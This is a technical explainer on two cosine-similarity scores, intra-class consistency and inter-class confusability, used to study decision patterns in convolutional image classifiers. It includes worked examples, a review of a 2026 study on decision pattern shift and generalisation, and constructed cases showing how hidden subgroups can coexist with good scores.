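# Intra-class consistency and inter-class confusability: what two similarity scores show about the inside of an image classifier, and what they hide

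## Channels, class averages and the two scores

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the network's weights, until the network labels most of the example pictures correctly. It is easy to measure how often the trained network is right, but harder to measure whether it handles all the cats in the same way. It might rely on fur in one picture and on the sofa under the cat in the next, and answer "cat" both times.

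*Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each image by a list of numbers, one for each feature detector in a late layer of the network, and compares these lists using two scores. Intra-class consistency measures how alike the lists are among images of one class. Inter-class confusability measures how close a class's average list is to that of the most similar other class. Both scores are simple enough to work out by hand.

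### From pixels to a class score

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. The networks discussed here are convolutional. Their first layer consists of small filters, each a block of 27 weights (three by three pixels, times three colours). The network slides each filter across the picture, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. This produces a grid of numbers, which are large where the picture matches the filter. A step called ReLU then usually replaces negative numbers with zero. Later layers apply their filters to the previous layer's grids in the same way, so they can respond to combinations of simpler features, perhaps an ear or a wheel.

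A channel is one such detector, and its grid of outputs is its map. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a family of convolutional networks that is still a common test bed. The paper's design for CIFAR-10 shrinks the maps from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16 and then to 8 by 8. The last convolutional layer has 64 channels, so by then each picture has become 64 maps, each with 8 × 8 = 64 numbers. Its networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, end in 7 by 7 maps, with 512 channels in the shallower versions and 2,048 in the deeper ones.

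Next, global average pooling replaces each map with the average of its numbers. Where in the picture a channel responded no longer matters, only how much it responded overall. The output layer then computes one score for each class, the logit, as a weighted sum of these averages:

$$g_c(x) = b_c + \sum_k W_{ck}\,F_k(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $F_k(x)$ is the pooled average of channel $k$, $W_{ck}$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is the bias, a constant for each class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The two scores describe only this output layer, which is a small part of the network. A 14-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) has 174,128 weights, of which 640 (64 channels times ten classes) connect the pooled channels to the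 logits.

Some channels detect things that a person would recognise. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, after training it to name types of scene. One channel responded to airplanes, although no training label mentioned them. The team also switched channels off to find out which ones the network needed. The intact network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to 64.0% without the four channels most important for ski resorts, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and to 53.5% without the top 20. It was 77.7% with only those 20 left on and the layer's other 492 channels off.

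A class can depend on a small set of channels, so it makes sense to ask which ones, but naming what they represent is harder. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that only a small fraction of channels match a named concept even by a lenient standard, and that as many as 37 channels in a ResNet are associated with the concept "airplane". Neither score requires these names, since both identify channels only by number.

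### Two ways to describe one image

The simplest list is the activation pattern, the pooled averages themselves:

$$a(x) = (F_1(x), \ldots, F_K(x))$$

with $K$ the number of channels. It involves no class at all. A channel can respond strongly to a picture and still do next to nothing for the answer "cat", because the cat weight on that channel is close to zero.

The decision pattern takes this into account. For an image $x$ and a chosen class $c$, Deng and colleagues multiply each pooled average by a measure of how much the class-$c$ logit depends on that channel:

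$$p^c_k(x) = w^c_k\,F_k(x), \qquad w^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial g_c(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

$A^k_{ij}$ is the number at position $(i,j)$ in the map of channel $k$, and $Z$ is the number of positions, 64 in the CIFAR-10 network. The derivative is the rate at which the logit would rise if that number rose a little, and $w^c_k$ is the derivative's average over the map. The weight comes from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a method for drawing heat maps of the image regions behind an answer. Grad-CAM adds the weighted channels together at each position to show where the evidence is. The decision pattern instead averages over positions and keeps the channels separate.

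In a network that pools and then applies one linear layer, raising one number in a map by a small amount raises the pooled average by $1/Z$ of that amount and the logit by $W_{ck}/Z$ of it. This holds at every position, so $w^c_k = W_{ck}/Z$. The gradient weight is therefore the output-layer weight up to a constant, as Selvaraju and colleagues prove in an appendix. Because this weight is the same for every image, two cats can have different cat patterns only if their activations differ. The entries of a pattern add up to $(g_c - b_c)/Z$, so the pattern divides the logit, apart from the bias, among the channels. The sum is no longer exact for a network like the VGG-16 above, which has three more layers after its last maps. There the gradient can change from image to image, and Deng and colleagues treat the sum as an approximation.

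Suppose an image has pooled averages $(2, 3, 1)$ in three channels, and the output weights for "cat" are $(2, 1, 0)$. Leaving out the constant $Z$, its cat pattern is $(4, 3, 0)$. If the weights for "truck" are $(-1, 0, 3)$, the same image's truck pattern is $(-2, 0, 3)$. Heat maps of a single image also differ by class. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) applied the output weights of different classes to one photograph of a building. The weights for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and those for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

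For the two scores, each image contributes only the pattern for its own correct label, whatever the network answered.

### The formulas

Cosine similarity measures how far two lists of numbers, read as arrows, point the same way. Multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \lVert u\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}$$

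Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Length doesn't affect it, so $(4,3,0)$ and $(8,6,0)$ have similarity 1. Activation patterns have no negative entries after ReLU, so their similarities are between 0 and 1. Decision patterns can have negative entries because output weights can be negative, so their similarities can fall below zero.

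Intra-class consistency is the average similarity over all pairs of images in the class. For a class $c$ with images $x_1, \ldots, x_n$:

$$S_{\text{intra}}(c) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(p^c(x_i),\,p^c(x_j)\big)$$

The fraction in front is one over the number of pairs, with each pair counted once.

The other score needs the class-mean pattern. Deng and colleagues first scale every pattern to length 1 and only then take the average:

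$$m_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p^c(x_i)}{\lVert p^c(x_i)\rVert}$$

Without the scaling, an image with a pattern ten times as long as the others would count for ten images in the average. Inter-class confusability is then the highest similarity between this mean and the mean of any other class:

$$S_{\text{inter}}(c) = \max_{c' \neq c}\cos(m_c,\,m_{c'})$$

Each mean uses the weights of its own class, so the mean for cats uses the cat weights. The scores for activation patterns use $a(x)$ in place of $p^c(x)$ throughout.

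### Three classes by hand

Here are seven images in three classes, with three channels.

| Image | Decision pattern | Length | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | (0.80, 0.60, 0) |
| Cat 2 | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | (0.60, 0.80, 0) |
| Cat 3 | (8, 6, 0) | 10 | (0.80, 0.60, 0) |
| Dog 1 | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) |
| Dog 2 | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) |
| Truck 1 | (−3, 0, 4) | 5 | (−0.60, 0, 0.80) |
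| Truck 2 | (0, −3, 4) | 5 | (0, −0.60, 0.80) |

The cats make three pairs. Cats 1 and 2 have similarity $(12+12)/25 = 0.96$, and so do cats 2 and 3. The vectors for cats 1 and 3 point in the same direction, so their similarity is 1. The average is 0.973. The dogs make one pair, with similarity $(4+2+2)/9 = 0.889$. The trucks also make one pair, with similarity $16/25 = 0.64$, to which only the third channel contributes.

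Confusability is calculated from the average of each class's scaled patterns. The cat mean is (0.733, 0.667, 0), the dog mean is (0.667, 0.5, 0.5) and the truck mean is (−0.3, −0.3, 0.8). The dot product of the cat and dog means is 0.822, and dividing it by their lengths, 0.991 and 0.972, gives a similarity of 0.854. The same calculation gives −0.468 for cat and truck, and 0.057 for dog and truck. A class's confusability is its highest similarity to any other class, so cat and dog both score 0.854 and truck scores 0.057.

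| Class | Intra-class consistency | Inter-class confusability | Most similar class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.973 | 0.854 | Dog |
| Dog | 0.889 | 0.854 | Cat |
| Truck | 0.640 | 0.057 | Dog |

The order of operations differs between the scores, and this is easy to overlook. Consistency compares images and then averages the comparisons. Confusability averages images and then compares the averages. A little algebra shows what goes missing in the second case. The squared length of a class mean depends only on the number of images and the consistency:

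$$\lVert m_c\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\,S_{\text{intra}}(c)$$

For the trucks this is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.64 = 0.82$, so the mean has length 0.906. The more the images of a class differ in direction, the shorter their mean. The cosine in the confusability formula divides by that length, which removes this effect. A tight class and a scattered one therefore get the same confusability if their means point the same way. A mean can also point in a direction that few of the images share.

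### What high and low scores are supposed to mean

Deng and colleagues interpret high consistency as a sign that the network has a stable way of supporting a class across its images, and low confusability as a sign that this support differs from that of other classes. They report this desirable combination for most of the networks they tested. The definitions don't specify what counts as high or low.

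The cats and dogs in the example have high values on both scores. Images within each class have similar patterns, but the two classes use much the same channels. Such classes are entangled, meaning that their patterns lie along overlapping directions. The trucks have lower consistency and almost no confusability. A network might produce that result if it had two ways of recognising a truck, neither much like the way it recognises animals. The worst case would be low consistency with high confusability, where the images share no pattern but their average still resembles that of another class.

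*Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) uses "entangled" in a slightly different sense. Its measure compares how close each image is to images of its own class and to images of other classes, without using class means. Among the seven images, Dog 1 has similarity 0.933 to Cat 1 but only 0.889 to Dog 2, so its nearest neighbour is a cat, which neither of the two scores shows. Frosst and colleagues also note that entanglement can be low even when a class is split into several separate clusters, which is a reason to score consistency as well.

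Their results suggest the choice of layer matters too. In the last block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, entanglement fell throughout training in the block's output layer, but in the layers before it, entanglement dropped at first and then rose. Scores from the output layer, which comes just before pooling, are therefore a poor guide to how separate the classes are in earlier layers.

Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) made a similar comparison in the brain long before, in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*. They scanned six people as they looked at faces, cats, houses and five other kinds of picture. They split each person's scans into two halves and checked whether the response to chairs, for example, in one half correlated better with chairs in the other half than with shoes. It did in 96% of such pairwise comparisons. Unlike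 the formulas above, their method compared averages even within a category, after subtracting the mean response across all categories. Cowell and Cottrell questioned the interpretation in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, where they ran pattern analyses on a single artificial network and got results consistent both with this study and with a later one that contradicted it.

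## The 2026 decision-pattern study

In May 2026, Deng and colleagues published a study of why a classifier does worse on new images than on the images it learned from. They argue that earlier researchers mostly studied changes in the data, the representations or the outputs, and explained little about how the network's way of reaching a decision changes between training and test. They propose to measure that change directly. They first use the two scores as evidence that each class has its own decision pattern, because a class average is a poor reference point if few images resemble it. They then measure how far each test image departs from the pattern of its class, and check whether the images that depart further also have larger errors.

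### Scores on four datasets

The study uses convolutional networks from the VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet families. Its GoogLeNet is apparently Inception-v4, a later member of that family. Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the datasets are CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. A decision pattern has 64 entries in the ResNet-20 used for CIFAR-10, 512 in VGG16 and 1,536 in GoogLeNet. The study uses activation patterns as the baseline. It reports one number for each combination of network and dataset, presumably an average over the classes.

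| Network | Dataset | Consistency, decision | Consistency, activation | Confusability, decision | Confusability, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.894 | 0.109 | 0.542 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.989 | 0.976 | 0.259 | 0.422 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.577 | 0.612 |
| VGG16 | TinyImageNet | 0.845 | 0.586 | 0.492 | 0.463 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.835 | 0.722 | 0.415 | 0.520 |
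| GoogLeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.189 | 0.394 |
| GoogLeNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.980 | 0.917 | 0.268 | 0.470 |
| GoogLeNet | TinyImageNet | 0.934 | 0.823 | 0.377 | 0.652 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.929 | 0.810 | 0.381 | 0.664 |

The result is clearest for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. The activation means of a class and its nearest neighbour have a similarity of 0.542, which is an angle of about 57 degrees. For decision patterns, the similarity is 0.109, or about 84 degrees, so the means are almost perpendicular.

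Deng and colleagues also plotted individual patterns. In each image's pattern, only a few channels contribute strongly and most contribute almost nothing, especially in GoogLeNet. Two images of the same class can look quite different and still have very similar patterns. The cosine between two patterns depends mainly on the strong channels, so differences among the weak ones hardly affect it.

The appendix summarizes consistency as typically above 0.9 and never below 0.83, and confusability as almost always below 0.5. The counts in the table support this summary. For decision patterns, seven of the nine consistency values are above 0.9, and eight of the nine confusability values are below 0.5. The two lower consistency values are both for VGG16, on TinyImageNet (0.845) and ImageNet (0.835). GoogLeNet stays at about 0.93 on both datasets, so the images alone can't explain VGG16's lower values.

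VGG16 on CIFAR-100 has the only confusability value above 0.5. It scores 0.577 there, and its consistency is also at its highest, 0.993. Images of the same class have nearly identical patterns, but the average class has a neighbour only about 55 degrees away. Weighting the channels by class made little difference here, since the confusability of the activation patterns is 0.612.

On TinyImageNet, VGG16's activation patterns separate the classes slightly better than its decision patterns do (confusability of 0.463 against 0.492). The activation patterns are also very scattered within each class, with a consistency of only 0.586, and confusability does not measure this scatter.

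The appendix goes too far in concluding that activation patterns, unlike decision patterns, do not form a cohesive and well-separated space. VGG16's activation patterns on CIFAR-10 have a consistency of 0.976, higher than the 0.956 for GoogLeNet's decision patterns on the same dataset. The confusability scores are also not fully comparable, because only decision patterns can have negative cosines, and multiplying by each class's own weights can separate two class means even where the activations are the same.

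It is unclear how many classes the ImageNet scores cover. For the correlation experiments described below, the team trained its ImageNet networks on a subset of 50 classes to save computation. If the scores come from the same networks, each class had 49 possible neighbours instead of 999. Adding classes can raise a given network's confusability but cannot lower it, so a value of 0.4 would be more impressive with 1,000 classes than with 50.

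### Decision pattern shift and the generalisation gap

The main new measure in the paper is decision pattern shift. For an image $x$ with correct class $c$, it is one minus the cosine between the image's pattern and the mean pattern of that class over the training images:

$$\mathrm{DPS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(p^c(x),\, m_c\big)$$

The three cats in the earlier hand-worked example have a mean pattern of (0.733, 0.667, 0). A new cat with the pattern (3, 1, 2) has a cosine of 0.773 to this mean, so its shift is 1 − 0.773 = 0.227. An image whose pattern points in the same direction as the mean has a shift of zero.

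The shift is closely linked to intra-class consistency. The average cosine between the training images and their class mean equals the length of that mean, which for a large class is about the square root of the consistency. In a class with a consistency of 0.993, the training images have an average shift of about 0.004. With a consistency of 0.835, the average is about 0.086, so a test image has to shift a good deal further before it stands out.

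Deng and colleagues compare the shift with the same image's generalisation gap, which is the image's loss minus the average loss of the training images in its class. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is near zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

Across CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the ImageNet subset, the correlation between shift and gap over individual test images was at least 0.78 for every network, with ImageNet slightly lower than the others. According to the abstract, nearly all values were above 0.8. VGG16 on CIFAR-100 reached 0.930. A straight line accounts for about 61% of the variation in the gap at the lowest correlation and 86% at VGG16's. The team also found strong linear trends when it averaged both quantities over each class and over each whole dataset. The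 dataset-level trend is based on far fewer points, because each point is one pairing of a dataset with a network.

Both quantities use the correct label of the test image, and anyone who has that label can calculate the loss directly instead of estimating it from the shift. This matters little for explaining errors, but the paper also proposes the shift as an early warning of poor generalisation. When the network is in use, the correct label is missing. The obvious substitute is the class the network predicted, but a wrongly classified image may lie quite close to the mean of that wrong class.

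*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a measurement of this kind for a ten-class image classifier, using distance from the centre of the predicted class. Misclassified images were further from the centre on average, at a standardised distance of 0.714 against 0.558 for correctly classified ones. But distance was worse at detecting errors than the network's confidence, and combining it with the confidence signals made error detection worse. *ShiftGuard* measured distance between feature vectors, so a test with decision patterns might give a different result.

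The paper then examines the whole distribution of shifts over a test set, which it calls the spectrum. The team trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and tested it under increasingly difficult conditions. For classes on which accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points between training and test, the shifts were concentrated near zero. For damaged versions of the pictures, the shifts increased steadily from artificial snow (accuracy down by about 25%) to blur (about 50%) to altered contrast (about 70%). The distribution for STL-10, another photograph collection with much the same classes, was very similar to that for ordinary CIFAR-10 test images from the harder classes, and accuracy fell by less than 20%. For coloured digits, where the colour had revealed the label during training, the distribution had several separate peaks.

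### From the sum of contributions to the cosine

Deng and colleagues offer a derivation to explain the linear correlation. It treats the loss as a function of one number, the logit of the correct class, and holds the logits of all other classes fixed. Let $\bar g_c$ be the average logit of class $c$ over its training images, $\bar P_c$ the probability that goes with it, and $\Delta = g_c(x) - \bar g_c$ the difference for a new image. A second-order expansion around the training average gives

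$$\mathcal{L}(x) \approx -\log \bar P_c - (1-\bar P_c)\,\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar P_c(1-\bar P_c)\,\Delta^2$$

The logit is approximately the sum of the channel contributions, so $\Delta$ is approximately the sum of the differences between the image's pattern and the average pattern:

$$\Delta \approx \sum_k \big(p^c_k(x) - \bar p^c_k\big)$$

The coefficient of $\Delta^2$ is at most 0.125. According to the study, the linear term dominates for modest differences, so the loss rises roughly in proportion to the departure from the average pattern.

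The approximation holds only when $\Delta$ is modest. The linear and quadratic coefficients both contain the factor $1-\bar P_c$, so they shrink together, and the quadratic term overtakes the linear one once $|\Delta|$ exceeds $2/\bar P_c$, which is about 2 for a well-trained network. If $\bar P_c = 0.99$ and an image's logit is 5 below average, the expansion gives a loss of 0.18, while the exact formula gives 0.92. The approximation is therefore poor for images with large losses, which strongly influence a correlation.

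Another difficulty is that the derivation concerns the sum of contributions, which depends on their size, whereas the shift uses the cosine, which depends only on their direction. The averages also differ, because $\bar p^c$ in the derivation is the mean of the raw patterns, while the shift uses patterns scaled to length 1. The image from the earlier example, with pooled averages (2, 3, 1), shows what can go wrong. For simplicity, the only classes are "cat", with output weights (2, 1, 0), and "truck", with output weights (−1, 0, 3), and there is no bias.

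| Version of the image | Pooled averages | Cat pattern | Cat logit | Truck logit | Loss | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 3, 1) | (4, 3, 0) | 7 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| All channels halved | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | (2, 1.5, 0) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.004 |
| Evidence from channel 2 only | (0, 7, 0.33) | (0, 7, 0) | 7 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.327 |
| Channel 3 stronger | (2, 3, 5) | (4, 3, 0) | 7 | 13 | 6.002 | 0.004 |

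Halving every channel halves the cat logit and makes the loss about twenty times as large, but the shift doesn't change because the pattern keeps its direction. In the third row, the shift is large but the loss is unchanged, because different channels add up to the same logit.

The last row is the biggest problem for the derivation, which leaves out this case by holding the other logits fixed. Channel 3 has no weight for "cat", so the cat pattern is unchanged, but its large weight for "truck" leads the network to give the wrong answer with high confidence. A classifier can go wrong through stronger evidence for another class as easily as through weaker evidence for the correct one.

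Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the sum and the cosine are different quantities, but say that in practice the two usually rise and fall together, and that the relation is roughly linear in the cases they studied. The correlations are the main evidence for this empirical claim. It is plausible for images that lack some of the usual features of their class. If the original cat loses its first channel, its pattern becomes (0, 3, 0), which lowers the sum from 7 to 3 and raises the shift to 0.327.

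Some older evidence also suggests that uniform shrinking is uncommon, at least when the damage is random noise. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) tracked a ResNet's feature vectors during training, for clean images and for images with added noise. The average lengths of the two sets stayed close, while their average cosine similarities grew further apart. Noise therefore mostly changed the direction of the features, which favours a measure of direction. The paper also found that the network's confidence did not adapt as its accuracy fell, and linked this to the lengths, which barely responded to the noise. It studied feature vectors without class weights, and length may matter more under other changes, such as fading an image towards grey.

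The reported correlations are measurements, so they remain valid whether or not the derivation explains them. However, the derivation cannot guarantee a similar correlation for a new network or a new kind of image.

### Noisy labels and activation shift

In one test designed to weaken the correlation, the team trained VGG16 from scratch on CIFAR-100 after randomly corrupting 20% of the training labels. The correlation between shift and gap across individual images fell from 0.930 to 0.855, and it fell further with 40% of the labels corrupted. They attribute this to wrong labels making the patterns within a class inconsistent or splitting them into several groups, which makes the class mean a less reliable reference.

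A correlation of 0.855 is still high, and it exceeds the lowest value among the networks with clean labels. One reason may be that a minority of unusual images has little effect on an average. Suppose 80 images of a class point in one direction and 20 mislabelled ones point in a single perpendicular direction. The class mean still has a cosine of 0.97 to the direction of the 80. Mislabelled images that point in many different directions would tilt it even less. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that all the training images of a class share one pattern.

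The other comparison is between decision pattern shift and activation shift, the same measure calculated from activation patterns. Their overall correlations with the generalisation gap are comparable. Weighting channels by class therefore improves most of the scores in the table but does not make the shift a clearly better predictor of error.

Deng and colleagues argue that the two measures flag different images. For VGG16 on TinyImageNet, nearly 40% of the correct predictions had a substantial activation shift but a small decision shift. They interpret these activation shifts as harmless changes in channels that the class doesn't use and that its weights suppress. That interpretation fits images the network classified correctly, though the percentage depends on the thresholds used to define small and substantial shifts.

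The same suppression can be a drawback for images the network got wrong. In the last row of the constructed example, strengthening channel 3 turns the activation pattern by about 39 degrees but does not change the cat pattern, so only activation shift would flag the image. Counting the wrong predictions that have a small decision shift would show how often this happens in real networks.

### Related measurements in other studies

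No one seems to have published a replication of the study yet. The closest evidence comes from work on whether the geometry of a network's classes predicts its errors, though that work uses somewhat different measures.

Deng and colleagues interpret their correlations to mean that a network generalises well when its decision patterns stay consistent. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) had tested a similar idea on damaged CIFAR-10 images in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*. They grouped the images by predicted class and measured how tightly each group clustered around its own centre. They were surprised to find that this compactness was "largely irrelevant" to the error rate. The distance between the group centres and the overall centre accounted for about 97% of the variation in error across types and degrees of damage, averaged over three networks.

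The two findings can both be true. Decision pattern shift measures an image's distance from where its class was during training, whereas compactness measures distance from where the group is now. If damage moves all the images of a class to a new place together, they stay compact and their shifts are all large. The spectra are consistent with this, since Deng and colleagues report that the distribution of shifts narrows as it moves upward. Test images can therefore be consistent with one another even if the network no longer handles them as it did in training.

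Deng and colleagues computed their image-level correlations within one trained network, so the correlations don't show whether networks with more consistent classes are better. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues compared many networks in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026). They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with different settings, and all had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network, trained a new output layer for unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and examined which properties of the CIFAR-10 features had predicted success on the new classes.

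Networks that had compressed their classes too much did worse on the new classes. The useful predictors included effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the images of a class vary, with more weight on the images that matter most for telling classes apart. One of the simpler measures was the average angle between pairs of feature vectors within a class, which is close to intra-class consistency for activation patterns. The researchers classed it as a statistical measure and found that such measures predicted success only weakly.

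The team then applied the result to published ImageNet networks that come with two sets of trained weights. In 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), effective dimension and a related measure correctly predicted which set would do better on a new dataset. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

This is compatible with the results of Deng and colleagues, who kept the classes the same. When Chou and colleagues tested on damaged pictures of the original classes, compression no longer predicted performance, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. But high consistency isn't always good, because a network can reach it by discarding differences within a class, such as those among cats, that a later task would need.

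Deng and colleagues name vision transformers as a next step for their method. These are newer image networks whose main units are not convolutional channels. In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) have already tried a related approach on them. They extract a circuit (a set of internal connections that influence the output) rather than channel contributions, and measure how it changes when the images change. Their circuit shift score needs no labels for the new images, and its correlation with performance was on average 34.1% better than that of existing label-free measures. They have released their code.

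## Constructed classes with good scores and hidden subgroups

Classes with very different internal structure can have consistency above 0.9 and confusability below 0.5, the scores that Deng and colleagues take as evidence that a network supports each class in one stable way. The examples below use constructed classes, whose scores follow from the two formulas. They show which internal structures are compatible with good scores, but not how often trained networks have them.

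### Consistency and the length of the mean

The link between a class's consistency and the length of its mean, used in the hand-worked example, has a short proof. Let $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ be the patterns scaled to length 1 and $m$ their mean. The cosine of two such vectors is simply their dot product. The squared length of their sum contains each vector's product with itself, which is 1, and each pair's product twice:

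$$n^2\lVert m\rVert^2 = \Big\lVert \sum_i u_i \Big\rVert^2 = n + 2\sum_{i<j} u_i\cdot u_j = n + n(n-1)\,S_{\text{intra}}$$

Solving for consistency gives

$$S_{\text{intra}} = \frac{n\lVert m\rVert^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

In a large class, this is almost exactly $\lVert m\rVert^2$. A class of 5,000 images with 64 channels has 320,000 entries in its patterns, but once the patterns are scaled to length 1, those entries affect consistency only through the length of the average pattern.

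Statisticians who work with directions call $\lVert m\rVert$ the mean resultant length. *Ripples reflect a spectrum of synchronous spiking activity* applies the all-pairs average to brain recordings, to measure how regularly a neuron fires at the same point of a rhythm. It uses pairs so that the result doesn't depend on the number of observations. Consistency has the same advantage, because its formula corrects for the fact that $\lVert m\rVert^2$ averages $1/n$ instead of zero for $n$ random directions.

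The weakness comes from reducing a class to one direction and one length. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), which analyses 64-number descriptions of satellite images, warns about a standard statistical model built on these two quantities. The model describes a class as one round blob, which is accurate only if the class is a single cluster.

### One image in twenty

Suppose 95% of the images in class A have patterns along one direction, and the other 5% have patterns along a perpendicular direction. All the patterns in class B lie along the second direction. With these two directions as axes, the mean of A is (0.95, 0.05) and the mean of B is (0, 1).

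The squared length of A's mean is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, so for a large class the consistency of A is 0.905. The cosine between the class means is 0.05/0.951 = 0.053, about half the lowest confusability that Deng and colleagues report for any network. Both scores are good, yet one A image in twenty has exactly the pattern of class B.

A network with this structure can still classify every image correctly. Take four channels and no bias, with output weights (1, 1, 0, −1) for A and (0, 1, −1, 0) for B. Leaving out the constant $Z$ again, the decision patterns are:

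| Images | Pooled averages | Pattern for own class | Logit for A | Logit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 5% of A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| All of B | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Channel 2 supports both classes. Channel 3, which counts against B, and channel 4, which counts against A, separate the A minority from B. Neither appears in the patterns, because each pattern contains only the contributions to the logit of the image's own class. Accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the overlap. Researchers have studied how often trained networks contain such a minority, using merged CIFAR-10 labels and ImageNet classes.

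The size of the minority can vary. If a fraction $f$ of a large class lies along one perpendicular direction and the rest are identical, then

$$S_{\text{intra}} = (1-f)^2 + f^2 = 1 - 2f(1-f)$$

This also gives an upper limit on how many images could be in a hidden subgroup, given a published score. The ResNet's consistency of 0.973 on CIFAR-10 allows at most 1.4% of a class, or about 68 images out of 5,000, to be perpendicular to all the others. VGG16's 0.835 on ImageNet allows up to 9%. The published values are presumably averages over classes, so the limit could be higher for a single class. High scores rule out a large perpendicular subgroup, since a minority of 20% would lower consistency to 0.68.

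Subgroups that are closer together can be much larger. Two tight groups of equal size, separated by an angle $\theta$, have a consistency of $(1+\cos\theta)/2$, which is 0.90 when $\theta$ is 37 degrees ($\cos\theta = 0.8$). A class with no subgroups can have the same consistency. In the diffuse cloud in the table, every image is 18.4 degrees from the class mean, and the deviations point in unrelated directions.

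| Class | Consistency | Cosines between pairs of images | Cosines with the class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% at right angles | 0.905 | 1 for 90.5% of pairs, 0 for 9.5% | 0.999 for 95% of images, 0.053 for 5% |
| Two equal groups 37° apart | 0.90 | 1 for half the pairs, 0.8 for half | 0.949 for every image |
| Diffuse cloud, 64 channels | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 for nearly all pairs | 0.949 for every image |

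The two equal groups and the cloud have the same average score, and every image in both is equally far from its class mean. Every image therefore has the same decision pattern shift, 0.051, and no measure of distance from the mean can tell the two classes apart.

### Why the two scores are not on the same scale

It is tempting to subtract confusability from consistency, or at least to read a consistency of 0.9 and a confusability of 0.4 as if images were 0.9 similar to their own class and 0.4 similar to the nearest other one. The algebra doesn't allow this. Let $u_i$ be the scaled patterns of class A and $v_j$ those of class B. The average similarity over all pairs with one image from each class is

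$$\frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i,j} u_i\cdot v_j = m_A\cdot m_B = \lVert m_A\rVert\,\lVert m_B\rVert\,\cos(m_A, m_B)$$

This average is the counterpart of consistency. It equals the cosine of the two class means multiplied by both their lengths, while confusability is the cosine alone. Since neither length can exceed 1, a positive cosine is at least as large as the average similarity between the two classes' images. In the hand-worked example, the six cat–dog pairs have an average similarity of 0.822, while the class means have a cosine of 0.854.

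The difference grows as classes become more scattered. Suppose two large classes have exactly the same spread of patterns and a mean of length 0.5. The average similarity between images is 0.25, both within each class and between the two. But each class has a consistency of 0.25 and a confusability of 1, so a reader comparing the scores could wrongly conclude that its images are four times as similar to the other class as to their own.

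If a class and its nearest neighbour are about equally scattered, multiplying confusability by consistency gives a rough estimate of the average similarity between their images. For VGG16's activation patterns on TinyImageNet, a confusability of 0.463 becomes an average similarity of about 0.27, compared with a consistency of 0.586. For its decision patterns, 0.492 becomes about 0.42, compared with a consistency of 0.845. The images of neighbouring classes are therefore less similar than the confusability scores suggest, particularly for activation patterns.

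*Word Embeddings* (2020) describes the same effect in vectors that represent words. It first assumed that the average of two length-1 vectors would also have length 1, which it later calls "rather naive". The averages were shorter, and dividing them by their lengths raised the cosines.

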